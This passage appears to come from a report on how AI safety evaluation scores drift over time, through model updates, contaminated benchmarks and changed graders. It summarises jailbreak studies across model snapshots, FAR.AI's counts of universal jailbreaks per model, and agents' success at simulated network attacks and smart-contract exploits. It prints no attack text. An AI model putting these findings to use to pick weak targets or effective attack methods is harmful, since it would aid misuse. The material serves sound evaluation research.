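In October, the evaluator runs the new suite on the chatbot under its original name and gets 90%. The version released in January gives safe replies to the new attacks only 71% of the time, so reporting 90% as its record overstates its safety by 19 points. The error is easy to miss because 90% looks like a modest correction of the 92% in the developer's system card. A reader who compares the two figures will probably conclude that the January release has held up well against nine months of new attacks.

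The fall from 92% to 90% combines a harder suite with a better system. To separate them, one can change the suite first and then the model, or the model first and then the suite:

| Order | Effect of the new suite | Effect of the new version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite first | 92 to 71, or −21 | 71 to 90, or +19 | −2 |
| Model first | 97 to 90, or −7 | 92 to 97, or +5 | −2 |
| Average of both orders | −14 | +12 | −2 |

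Both orders are legitimate, and averaging their results avoids an arbitrary choice. Game theorists call this kind of average the Shapley value. On average, the new suite lowered the score by 14 points and the update raised it by 12. The method would also work for all five components of a score, but with an old and a new form of each, there would be 32 scores to measure and 120 orders to average, so evaluators do better to keep most of the components fixed.

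The update worked about equally well on both suites in proportion to how many replies were unsafe before it. It cut unsafe replies from 8% to 3% on the old suite, a 63% reduction, and from 29% to 10% on the new one, a 66% reduction. The gain in points was larger on the new suite (19 against 5) because more replies there were unsafe to begin with, so the difference does not show that the developer tuned the update to the new attacks.

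A set of attacks that the developer had not seen when it made the update would be a better check for tuning. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running AI systems safely, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. It also proposes counting the requests whose outcome changes between versions. In the example, these must make up between 19% and 39% of the new suite. The figure would be 39% if every request that now fails had been safe before. The update would then have made the system worse on 10% of requests while raising the average by 19 points.

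Outsiders often have only the 92% from the system card and the 90% from their own test. If nobody kept the released version, they can't run it on the new test to get the 71%. The 2-point fall might reflect a much harder suite and a much better system, as it does here, or a slightly harder suite and no improvement.

### Repeating the same tests on successive versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of changes in a commercial model, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime; half of them were. On this task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions.

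The fall in accuracy on primes doesn't show that GPT-4 had become much worse at arithmetic. In June it called almost every number composite, which was bound to be right about half the time. Chen and colleagues traced part of the change to the prompt, which told the model to reason step by step. The March snapshot followed that instruction, but the June one mostly gave only an answer. Without the instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. A prompt that suited the March snapshot was therefore a poor test of the June one, because it brought out a smaller share of what the model could do.

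*Test Before You Deploy* cites the same study for a drop from 52% to 10% in the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written, and describes the drop as occurring without a version change. But Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots. Their study shows how results could change for someone who used the undated model name. It does not show that OpenAI altered a snapshot after dating it.

*Do Anything Now* (2023) tested three snapshots of GPT-3.5 with jailbreak prompts collected from online communities. The prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the March and June 2023 snapshots but were much less effective on the November one, perhaps because OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time on that snapshot.

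*JailbreakRadar* (2024) reran its attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. All but one became less effective on GPT-3.5 from 16 February 2024, the day OpenAI pointed the undated model name at a newer snapshot. Results on GPT-4 were steadier. An evaluator who had recorded the model only as "GPT-3.5" would have seen what looked like a single model suddenly becoming safer.

Newer snapshots of a model can be less safe than older ones. Liu and colleagues tested three automated attack methods on successive versions of GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Among the GPT-3.5 snapshots, the one from November 2023 resisted jailbreaks best, so users who moved to the January 2024 snapshot lost some protection. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, which was the default, refused only 53.7% of forbidden questions even when they were undisguised. The latest GPT-4o snapshot generally resisted jailbreaks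 better than earlier ones, but among the mid-sized Llama models, the first generation resisted one of the methods better than its successors.

Resistance to jailbreaks sometimes came with losses elsewhere. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 scored 18.9% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, while the other two snapshots scored 87.4% and 74.2%. Liu and colleagues found that the November snapshot often ignored the required answer format. They suspect that new safety systems contributed to such losses, though they couldn't inspect the model to check. Results can also differ by type of attack. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) tested four GPT-3.5 snapshots against four privacy attacks and found that no snapshot was the most resistant to all four.

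These studies use "the same attack" in different senses. "Do Anything Now" reused fixed texts, while the methods in Liu and colleagues' study produced prompts to suit each model. A developer can block a known text without fixing the underlying weakness, so retesting with fixed texts tends to make a newer version look better than it is.

### Two results for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, available only to selected partners. AISI tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower,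 a simulated attack on industrial systems.

In May, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint (a snapshot from training) of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI said that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release.

Each checkpoint had only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the difference could be luck. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would occur about a quarter of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the difference is real, as does AISI's statement that the newer checkpoint's cyber results were stronger overall.

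*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, suggests that Mythos Preview only appeared to improve after its release. It distinguishes an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, from a much stronger "April" version that partners could use from 7 April, and it attributes the Cooling Tower successes to the April version. AISI describes its original tests as pre-deployment. If Epoch AI has matched the versions correctly, the partners had the stronger model from the first day, and the figure of 3 in 10 was never a result for the model Anthropic released.

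In that case, the result published in May is the better record of the April release. Neither a publication date nor a model's name is a reliable guide to what someone tested. A reader who took the figure of 3 in 10 as the record of the release would underestimate the model's danger.

The mix-up also affected comparisons between companies. Some people argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI points out that some of the benchmark results were for the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. On The Last Ones, each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

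Neither Mythos figure is an upper limit, because performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed per attempt in its April tests. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the success rates don't apply directly to well-protected companies.

### FAR.AI's common set of attacks

Published safety scores are hard to compare because they come from different versions, suites and budgets. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, removes some of these differences by running one set of attacks on several companies' models. Timm and colleagues made 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The attacks were attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber harm.

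Each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain and moved on to larger sets only if it worked on at least half. Timm and colleagues called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests.

| Model | Week of test | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
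| Grok 4.5 | 13 July | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 June | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 July | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 July | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The two older Anthropic and OpenAI models in the study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. The expert-guided attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological harm on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

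The table also gives a rough measure of how much elicitation affects results. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Both sets drew on the same techniques, and the main difference was one person's judgement about which to combine. If an evaluator had used random attacks at release and expert-guided ones later, an unchanged system would have seemed much more vulnerable in the second test.

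Some attacks may have succeeded even where the count of universal jailbreaks is zero. The automated grader also missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human labelers judged successful, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of those they judged failed. If those rates held for every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. Timm and colleagues argue that such errors don't change the ranking, which seems right given the size of the gaps.

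FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum. The standard covers accessible techniques, mostly from public sources, that other developers already have working defences against. Timm and colleagues write that meeting it "does not guarantee a secure model", and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The tests left out attacks that adapt to the model under test, which take more resources but can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems.

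These scores are retrospective, because FAR.AI had only just put the suite together. A failure can still be fair evidence about the release, because many of the techniques and defences were already public. A pass on Version 1.0 may not hold for later versions, even if the model hasn't changed, because FAR.AI plans to make the standard stricter as attacks improve.

The same suite could also produce better results later. Before publication, FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report, partly so that they could improve their security. If Google or xAI has since blocked these attacks, a rerun on the systems now called Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 would find fewer universal jailbreaks. The counts of 249 and 448 would still be correct for the systems people were using when FAR.AI tested them.

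## Models that already know the answers or the outcomes

An evaluator can leave the released model, the test and the grader unchanged and still get a misleading score, because the model may have learned the answers or outcomes during training. Developers train language models on web text, which includes published tests, their answers and accounts of how past events turned out, so a model may simply recall an answer rather than work it out.

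Contamination means that a model has read the test items or their answers. A model may also have read how a past event turned out without having seen any test about it. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to forecast, as of January 2022, where US interest rates will stand a year later. A model trained on text up to 2025 has almost certainly read the answer. A model that can search the web may also find later information during the test. Evaluators can restrict the search to pages dated before the event, but publishers sometimes edit a page without changing its date. An article dated 3 March can contain a correction from May or a sidebar of June's headlines. None of the studies below measures leaks from edited pages, though some evaluators avoid them by switching off web access.

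Leaked answers make a hacking test overstate how dangerous a model is, a safety test overstate how safely it behaves, and a forecasting test overstate how well it predicts. The filter model Qwen3Guard did much worse on new attacks than on public ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but the new attacks may simply have been harder.

If a share c of the items leaked, and the leak raised the model's success rate on those items from p to q, the overall score is too high by c × (q − p). For example, if 90% of the items leaked and the success rate on them rose by 10 percentage points, the error is 9 points. The items' dates often give a rough estimate of c. The gain q − p is harder to estimate, because nobody can run the same model without its memory of the leaked items.

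A contaminated score can still be a release-time score, since the model, the test and the answer key may all predate the release. But it isn't evidence of how the model will handle problems it hasn't seen. Contamination also distorts comparisons between model generations. A test published after model A's release can't be in A's training data but may be in model B's, so B can seem safer than A only because it was trained on the test.

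### EVMbench and the audits behind it

EVMbench illustrates how hard it is to tell whether contamination has raised a score. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released it on 18 February 2026 to test AI agents on smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and move money). OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent has to find flaws in a contract's code, repair them, or exploit them to drain the contract's funds. Most of the flaws come from public competitions in which human auditors look for bugs.

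On 2 March, the smart contract auditor OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that the best-performing models had probably been trained on the audit reports. It gave knowledge cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, while most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) estimated in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that about 36 of the 40 code repositories predate August 2025.

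EVMbench blocks web access, so an agent can't look up a report during the test. It also includes a marker string that lets developers filter the benchmark out of future training data. Neither measure addresses reports that a model has already learned. Still, the objection shows only that the models could have read the reports. OpenZeppelin says exposure is likely but doesn't demonstrate it, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorization.

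Contamination could also account for part of the apparent progress on EVMbench. Yukseloglu (2026) reports in *EVMbench*, Paradigm's launch post, that top models could exploit less than 20% of the critical bugs when the project began, and that GPT-5.3-Codex exploits over 70%. Newer models are probably more capable, but they may also have been trained on more of the audits.

OpenZeppelin also objected to the answer key. To limit the risk of memorization, its researchers reviewed only audits dated after August 2025, and they concluded that four of the listed flaws, all in the code of the payments blockchain Tempo, couldn't be exploited. One supposed attack, for example, relies on numbers wrapping around below zero, which the contract's version of its programming language prevents. Yukseloglu mentions tasks built from unreleased contracts, apparently including Tempo's, so some of the tasks that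 models are least likely to have read about also have disputed answers.

Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have published a reply. OpenAI's announcement is still dated 18 February but now lists 117 flaws and a top exploit score of 71.0%, down from the 120 flaws and 72.2% that Peng and colleagues cited from the benchmark's launch. OpenAI gives no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the company removed any of the disputed flaws.

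### A test on attacks that came after the models

Peng and colleagues also built a test from attacks that none of the models in their study could have read about in training. They collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts, each exploiting a single flaw, that took place after the newest model was released on 19 February 2026. A model's training data must predate its release, so using the release date is safer than relying on a stated knowledge cutoff.

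| Agent | Flaws found in EVMbench | Flaws found in the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 65.0% (13 of 20) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 59.1% (13 of 22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 55.0% (11 of 20) |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 42.9% (9 of 21) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% | 30.0% (6 of 20) |

Seven of the eight set-ups tested, including three more of GPT-5.3-Codex, found a larger share of the new flaws than of the old ones. If the EVMbench scores came mainly from memorization, we would expect the reverse. But the two sets may not be equally hard. Criminals had already exploited every flaw in the new set, and all or nearly all of the agents found six of the 22. So EVMbench scores could be several points too high even though scores on the new set are higher. The new set is also small, so the 95% interval for a result of 13 out of 20 is wide, from about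 43% to 82%.

The exploitation results suggest the opposite. The best agent scored 61.1% on EVMbench's exploitation tasks, while five agents had no success in 110 attempts on the new attacks. We would expect such a drop if the models had memorized the old exploits, but the setting alone could also explain it, because Peng and colleagues made the task harder. Their agents worked on copies of real blockchains, without hints, and had to make a net profit within six hours, whereas EVMbench uses a clean local chain.

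EVMbench's own results contain some evidence of contamination. All 26 set-ups found the flaw in an audit from March 2024, and none found either flaw in one from October 2025, as we would expect from contamination. But three other audits from 2024 had average detection rates of only 4%, although their reports had been public for well over a year. If the models were trained on those reports, it didn't help them much. A proper check would compare the same agent on older and newer audits of similar difficulty, but EVMbench has only about four newer repositories.

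### HindsightBench's four versions of one prompt

Contamination affects particular test items, which a test-maker can replace, but a model's knowledge of history is harder to avoid. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model's answers about a past date depend on its knowledge of that period. The paper is a single-author preprint and uses one main task.

Jia first built 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy, from January 2005 to June 2026, out of archived data vintages. Each snapshot contains only figures published by that month. A model receives one snapshot and writes eight short trading hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. Every snapshot comes in four versions, which differ only in their dating information:

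- *revealed*, with the true date and other context that identifies the period
- *date only*, with the true date but without the other identifying context
- *masked*, with neither
- *wrong date*, with the real data under a date shifted by 66 months

Jia then calculates how much more often a model predicts a fall in crisis months than in calm ones. The 11 crisis months are September 2008 to February 2009, March and April 2020, and three months of 2022. The calm months are all those in 2013, 2014 and 2017.

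Gap = share of bearish predictions in crisis months − share in calm months

The *date-trigger effect* is the part of this gap that appears when the model sees the date:

Date-trigger effect = Gap(date only) − Gap(masked)

The subtraction matters because economic data look bad in a crisis, so a good forecaster would be more bearish then even without hindsight. Suppose that with masked data a model makes bearish predictions for 50% of crisis months and 40% of calm ones, and that once it sees the dates it does so for 70% and 35%. The gap rises from 10 points to 35, so the effect of seeing the dates is 25 points.

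The *transplant effect* uses the wrong-date version. September 2008 and March 2014 are 66 months apart, for example, so the shift can put a calm date on crisis data or the reverse. Jia scores the same set of answers twice, first grouping the months by their false dates and then by their true ones:

Transplant effect = Gap(grouped by false date) − Gap(grouped by true date)

A model that relies on the data will have a larger gap under the true dates (a negative effect), while one that relies on what it associates with the label will have a larger gap under the false dates (a positive effect).

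Two further tests examine the model's memory. In the first, the model has to date a masked snapshot. In the second, it has to recall the market outcome from the date alone, 20 times over. The last month with a recall rate above 10% is the model's measured cutoff. Jia reports no cutoff for three small models, because their recalled outcomes were right no more often than chance.

### What the 15 models did

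Both effects were significantly positive in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. In those ten models, the date-trigger effect ranged from 14 to 42 percentage points and the transplant effect from 16 to 50. None of the three older models with usable data had a significant date-trigger effect. The table shows both effects for six of the 15 models.

| Model | Date-trigger effect | Transplant effect | Masked snapshots dated to the right year | Measured cutoff |
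|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4-flash | +41.6 | +30.9 | 95% | July 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +38.3 | +49.5 | 20% | October 2024 |
| GPT-5.5 | +21.5 | +16.1 | 100% | June 2025 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +19.3 | +18.1 | 9% | November 2024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +6.3 (not significant) | +1.6 (not significant) | 18% | April 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 (not significant) | +0.8 (not significant) | 18% | December 2023 |

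The dating results cover January 2005 to December 2024 for all six models. For four of them, this range includes some months after the model's measured cutoff, up to a year for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude Haiku 4.5 could rarely date a masked snapshot, yet it had the largest transplant effect. GPT-5.5 correctly dated almost every masked snapshot from this period, so masking hides very little from it, and the comparison with masked data may understate its hindsight.

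Both effects could also overstate a model's hindsight, because some of what the model associates with a date is information that people had at the time. A well-informed person in October 2008 knew that a large bank had just failed and would have been gloomier than someone who saw only the tables. Jia describes the leak as knowledge of the period, not necessarily recall of the outcome, and neither effect separates what people knew that month from what they learned later. A large effect is a good reason to distrust a model's historical forecasts, but it doesn't show how many points to subtract.

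Jia also found that the date isn't always the main clue. In GPT-5.4-mini, adding the date to a masked prompt widened the gap by 14.4 points, and restoring the other context widened it by another 19.4. Researchers who compared only the revealed and masked versions would have found the full 33.8-point increase and probably attributed all of it to the date.

The measured cutoffs of the 12 models spanned 22 months, from December 2023 to October 2025. Developers had published cutoff dates for seven of the models. The measured cutoff was earlier than the published date for five of these, by up to eight months, and a month later for one. A test that uses a single date to separate events covered by the training data from later events will therefore be wrong for some of the models.

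One model's results show how much this can matter. The model, whose figures match the row for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 11 of 16 masked snapshots (69%) to the right year over a window that began in February 2025. That would be impressive if it had no knowledge of those months, but about half of the window came before its measured cutoff in October 2025. After the cutoff, it dated only 3 of 8 correctly (38%). The samples are tiny, but the counts imply that it got all eight earlier months right, and chance alone would favour the earlier months this strongly only about 1% of the time.

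The method has practical limits. On Qwen3.6-27B, the date-trigger effect fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, and was no longer significant, when the weights ran at a higher numerical precision. Kimi-K2.6 used up its whole token budget on reasoning for 256 of the 258 dating questions and never answered them. In a smaller check, three models predicted government bond yields instead, and the date-trigger effect appeared in all three and the transplant effect in two. Jia fixed the main measures before calling any model outside the development set, and disclosed later corrections. Auditing a mid-priced commercial model costs $19 to $30, so other researchers could repeat the work.

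### How much memory adds to trading results

Several finance studies measure how much hindsight improves results in simulated trades. This evidence is less direct for AI safety, but finance's long records of outcomes make the effect easier to quantify.

In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) had models trade the shares of five large technology companies over six months of 2021, which their training data covered, and then over the second half of 2024, which came after their stated cutoffs or nearly so. Holding the shares returned about 25% in each period. The table shows each strategy's return relative to that, in percentage points.

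| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Following moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

The three standard models lost most or all of their advantage. Pitinf, a commercial family of models with a cutoff of January 2020, had no such fall in any of its three sizes. Both trading periods came after that cutoff, so Pitinf's training data covered neither. But the simple rules in the last three rows use no training data, and their results still moved by about 10 points. With only five shares and two half-years, market changes could explain part of the standard models' fall. Benhenda calls the work a proof of concept and wants tests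 with at least 20 to 30 shares and more periods.

*Profit Mirage* (2025) introduced a benchmark for information leakage in trading agents. Jia reports that the Sharpe ratios of the five systems the paper audited fell by 51% to 62% after the models' cutoffs. (The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a safe rate, divided by how much the returns vary.) Markets before and after a cutoff differ, so the models no longer remembering outcomes may not explain the whole drop.

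A cleaner design has two models judge the same events when only one could know the outcome. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, with yearly training-data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The models labelled about 61,000 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The unbiased set-up used the model whose cutoff was the year before each headline, while the biased one used the 2024 model for all of them.

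The Sharpe ratio of the resulting trades was 3.20 in the honest set-up and 3.65 in the biased one, so hindsight accounts for about 12% of the higher figure. Yan and colleagues then split the 2024 model's ratings into the rating that the earlier model gave and the difference between the two. They estimated

return = firm and date effects + β₁ × earlier rating + β₂ × (2024 rating − earlier rating) + error

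A positive β₂ means that the 2024 model added something the earlier model lacked. A difference of one standard deviation between the models went with an extra 0.264 percentage points of return the next day, and the result was highly significant. Yan and colleagues call this figure the lookahead premium. The total inflation was smaller, since the plain relation between ratings and returns rose only from 0.283 points to 0.330.

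Some of the premium may not come from memory. The 2024 model also did slightly better than the 2013 one on general language tests, averaging 41.8 against 39.4. Yan and colleagues think better data is an unlikely explanation, partly because honest results from PIT, another family of dated models, were stable from year to year.

ChronoGPT, a third model family, had no significant premium, probably because it predicted returns poorly. But the Sharpe ratio of its instruction-tuned version rose from 0.59 to 1.22 with the 2024 model as the judge, so ChronoGPT isn't a safe example of a model without hindsight.

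The inflation ranges from about a tenth of a Sharpe ratio to more than half. It depends so much on the model and the task that it would be wrong to apply any of these percentages to a safety score.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model to answer as if today were 1 March 2024 and to use nothing it learned later. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this kind of instruction on nine models with 470 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model was told to pretend that its knowledge ended before any of the outcomes. If the instruction worked, a model should do no better on questions that resolved before its real cutoff than on those that resolved after it.

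The instruction didn't work. Jia cites a 52% performance gap that remained between pretended and real ignorance. The comparison depends on the earlier and later questions being about equally hard. The researchers balanced them across six subject areas, but equal difficulty is hard to guarantee. Jia also cites a study of economic forecasts in which instructions to forget failed.

The result resembles Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students who knew an outcome couldn't answer as if they didn't. The causes may be quite different, but in both cases asking for a judgement independent of the outcome isn't enough to get one. In HindsightBench, recent models readily accept a false date. They will treat calm data as the start of a crisis if it is labelled that way, but an instruction to stop at a date doesn't remove the information they have about later years.

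### What the remedies remove and what they cost

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves, or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Masking dates and names | The most obvious cues to the period | The knowledge itself; useful context goes too |
| Training only on text up to a date | Later outcomes and later test items, if the dates are right | A new model for every date, usually a small one |
| Adjusting a model's outputs | Selected knowledge, without retraining the main model | Extra models, and access to the main model's word probabilities |
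| Testing only on later events | Both leaked answers and known outcomes | Waiting time, small samples and uneven difficulty |

Masking is useful as a quick check. If a score falls sharply once the dates are removed, the model relied partly on the dates. If the score doesn't fall, the model may have recognized the period anyway, as GPT-5.5 could. Models can also see through hidden names. Benhenda cites research in which models identified companies from context after the researchers had hidden their identities. Another study in Benhenda's survey found that hiding company names could improve forecasts, apparently because the names distracted the model. A change in either direction is therefore hard to interpret without further tests.

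Training a model on dated text gives a stronger guarantee. Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, instead of the date on the page. A page collected in 2015 may be from the 1990s, but it can't contain anything from 2016. They also needed new examples for the later training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, because existing ones can carry recent knowledge. They had a modern model write questions and answers from each year's documents, restricting it to words from the source and a list of ordinary connecting words.

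The main drawback of dated models is their quality. Each round of pretraining took a modest 2,000 or so hours of computing on A100 chips, but it produced a model of 1.3 billion parameters that scored about 24% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Pitinf's largest model has more than 500 billion parameters, but outsiders can't inspect its training data. A dated model can help show whether an event was predictable from what people had written by its cutoff date, but it can't show how well another model, such as Claude or GPT-5.5, forecasts.

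Output adjustment avoids retraining a large model by changing its outputs instead. In a method by Merchant and Levy that Benhenda and Jia both describe, two auxiliary models shift the probabilities that the main model gives to each possible next word. One auxiliary model has the knowledge to forget, and the other has the knowledge to retain. The result depends on how well the pair captures the unwanted knowledge. Many providers don't reveal the probabilities, so outsiders often can't use the method on commercial systems. *Profit Mirage* instead uses a counterfactual strategy called FactFin, and reports better risk-adjusted returns than existing methods on periods outside the training data.

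None of this helps with web pages that someone has edited. Jia requires evaluators to switch off search and other tools, which some models now have on by default. When search is part of the test, an evaluator could instead let the model search copies that a crawler saved before the date in question. As with Yan and colleagues' training data, a page can't contain anything written after it was collected, whatever date is printed on it.

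For claims about a released model, testing on later events is the best of these options because it applies to the model itself and doesn't require access to its training data. Refusal tests don't involve events, but new, unpublished prompts serve the same purpose. The main drawback of testing on later events is the small sample. Peng and colleagues ran their experiments between 28 February and 8 March 2026, so they had less than three weeks of attacks from after the last model's release. They have since published their data and scripts, and the training data of future models may include accounts of all 22 attacks.

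## Revised answer keys, changed graders and updated data

The score on an old test can change even if nobody runs the model again. Evaluators often keep a model's responses and can regrade them later with a corrected answer key or a newer grader. For example, a model might answer 42 to a maths problem in January and be marked wrong because the answer key gives 41. If someone corrects the key to 42 in June, the answer is marked right and the model's January score goes up.

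*Rescoring* means grading the model's original responses again with the revised key or new grader. *Rerunning* means giving the model the test again and grading its new responses. Rescoring isolates the effect of the key or grader because the responses are fixed. In a rerun, chance variation between attempts and any change the provider has made to the model can also affect the score. But when the question has changed, evaluators have to rerun the test, because a response to a badly worded problem is poor evidence of how the model would handle a well-worded one.

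A single revision can call for both rescoring old responses and collecting new ones. In January, METR (2026) replaced the task suite behind its time horizons and updated 53 of the existing tasks. For 13 of these, it changed only the estimate of how long a skilled person needs, so in principle it could have reused its stored passes and failures. The other 40 had new definitions and needed new attempts. METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Rescoring old responses may be the only option for a withdrawn model.

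### Old text and a newer toxicity grader

The most detailed study of rescoring is *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023), which examined Perspective API, a free content-moderation tool that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Researchers usually count any text that scores above 0.5 as toxic. The tool's maintainers retrain it from time to time, don't announce every update, and don't let users go back to an earlier version. The language models in the study are now outdated, but any safety suite that relies on an outside grader could have the same problem.

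Pozzobon and colleagues began by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with the API in February 2023. The dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its makers had scored the sentences before September 2020 and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale.

| | Published scores (2020) | New scores (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
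| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average toxicity of continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Whole sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale | 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Whole sentences in the least toxic quarter | 25,000 | 48,600 |

The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

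Many of the changes look like corrections. In the newer version, the score for the start of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for one about an Indonesian football club whose name looks rude in English fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The prompts whose scores rose most contained slurs and obscenities that the older version had missed.

Combining old and new scores can distort results. In the usual test, a model continues each prompt, the API scores the continuation, and researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues calculated the results of several early models in three ways: with the published scores throughout, with new scores for the continuations but old labels for the prompts, and with new scores for both. Most research used the second method, which made the models look less toxic than either of the others did. This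 is probably because the old labels put some 10,000 fairly mild prompts in the toxic group, and mild prompts are less likely to draw toxic continuations.

In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text of all 37 models in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark from Stanford University that adds new models as they appear. HELM had scored each model's text around the time the model joined and had not updated the score since. After the rescoring, the share of text classed as toxic changed for 13 of the models, and 24 changed places in the ranking.

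HELM had been running for only about six months at the time of the rescoring. OpenAI's text-curie-001 changed the most. Its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd, with the least toxic model ranked first. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models' scores had improved. The most recently added models kept their scores, as expected. They had originally looked safer than some older models partly because a more lenient version of the API had graded them.

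Pozzobon and colleagues found an even larger change in the toxicity score of UDDIA, a method published a few months earlier for making a language model less toxic. The score was the highest toxicity among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. It fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when they rescored the same text, and the API's maintainers had announced nothing that explained the drop. The UDDIA paper had taken the scores of rival methods from an older paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than in the published comparison, even though its own score had improved.

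### When the grader is another model

Safety suites now often use a general-purpose AI model as the grader, and developers replace these models frequently. Beyer and colleagues point out that jailbreak research teams use different graders, that few teams check the verdicts by hand, and that a grader can be biased for or against particular models and attacks. Replacing a biased grader would change some models' scores more than others, as happened on HELM.

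The error rates of FAR.AI's automated grader, 23.6% for missed jailbreaks and 2.3% for false alarms, help show how much a better grader could matter. If a is the true share of attacks that succeed, the grader will report

reported share = 0.764 × a + 0.023 × (1 − a)

If half of all attacks on a model succeed, this grader reports 39.4%. A perfect grader would report 50% for the same replies, so switching to it would make the model seem about 11 points less safe even though its output had not changed. If only 5% of attacks succeed, this grader reports 6.0%, so a perfect grader would make the model look slightly safer. The grader's two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. It makes a model look less safe than it is below that rate and safer than it is above it.

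The calculation assumes that error rates are the same for every model, which is doubtful given Beyer and colleagues' point about bias. There doesn't seem to be a study like Pozzobon and colleagues' for today's model graders. However, OpenAI recomputed some rates for GPT-5 after changing its graders, in a forecasting exercise that the next section describes.

### FrontierMath's corrected problems

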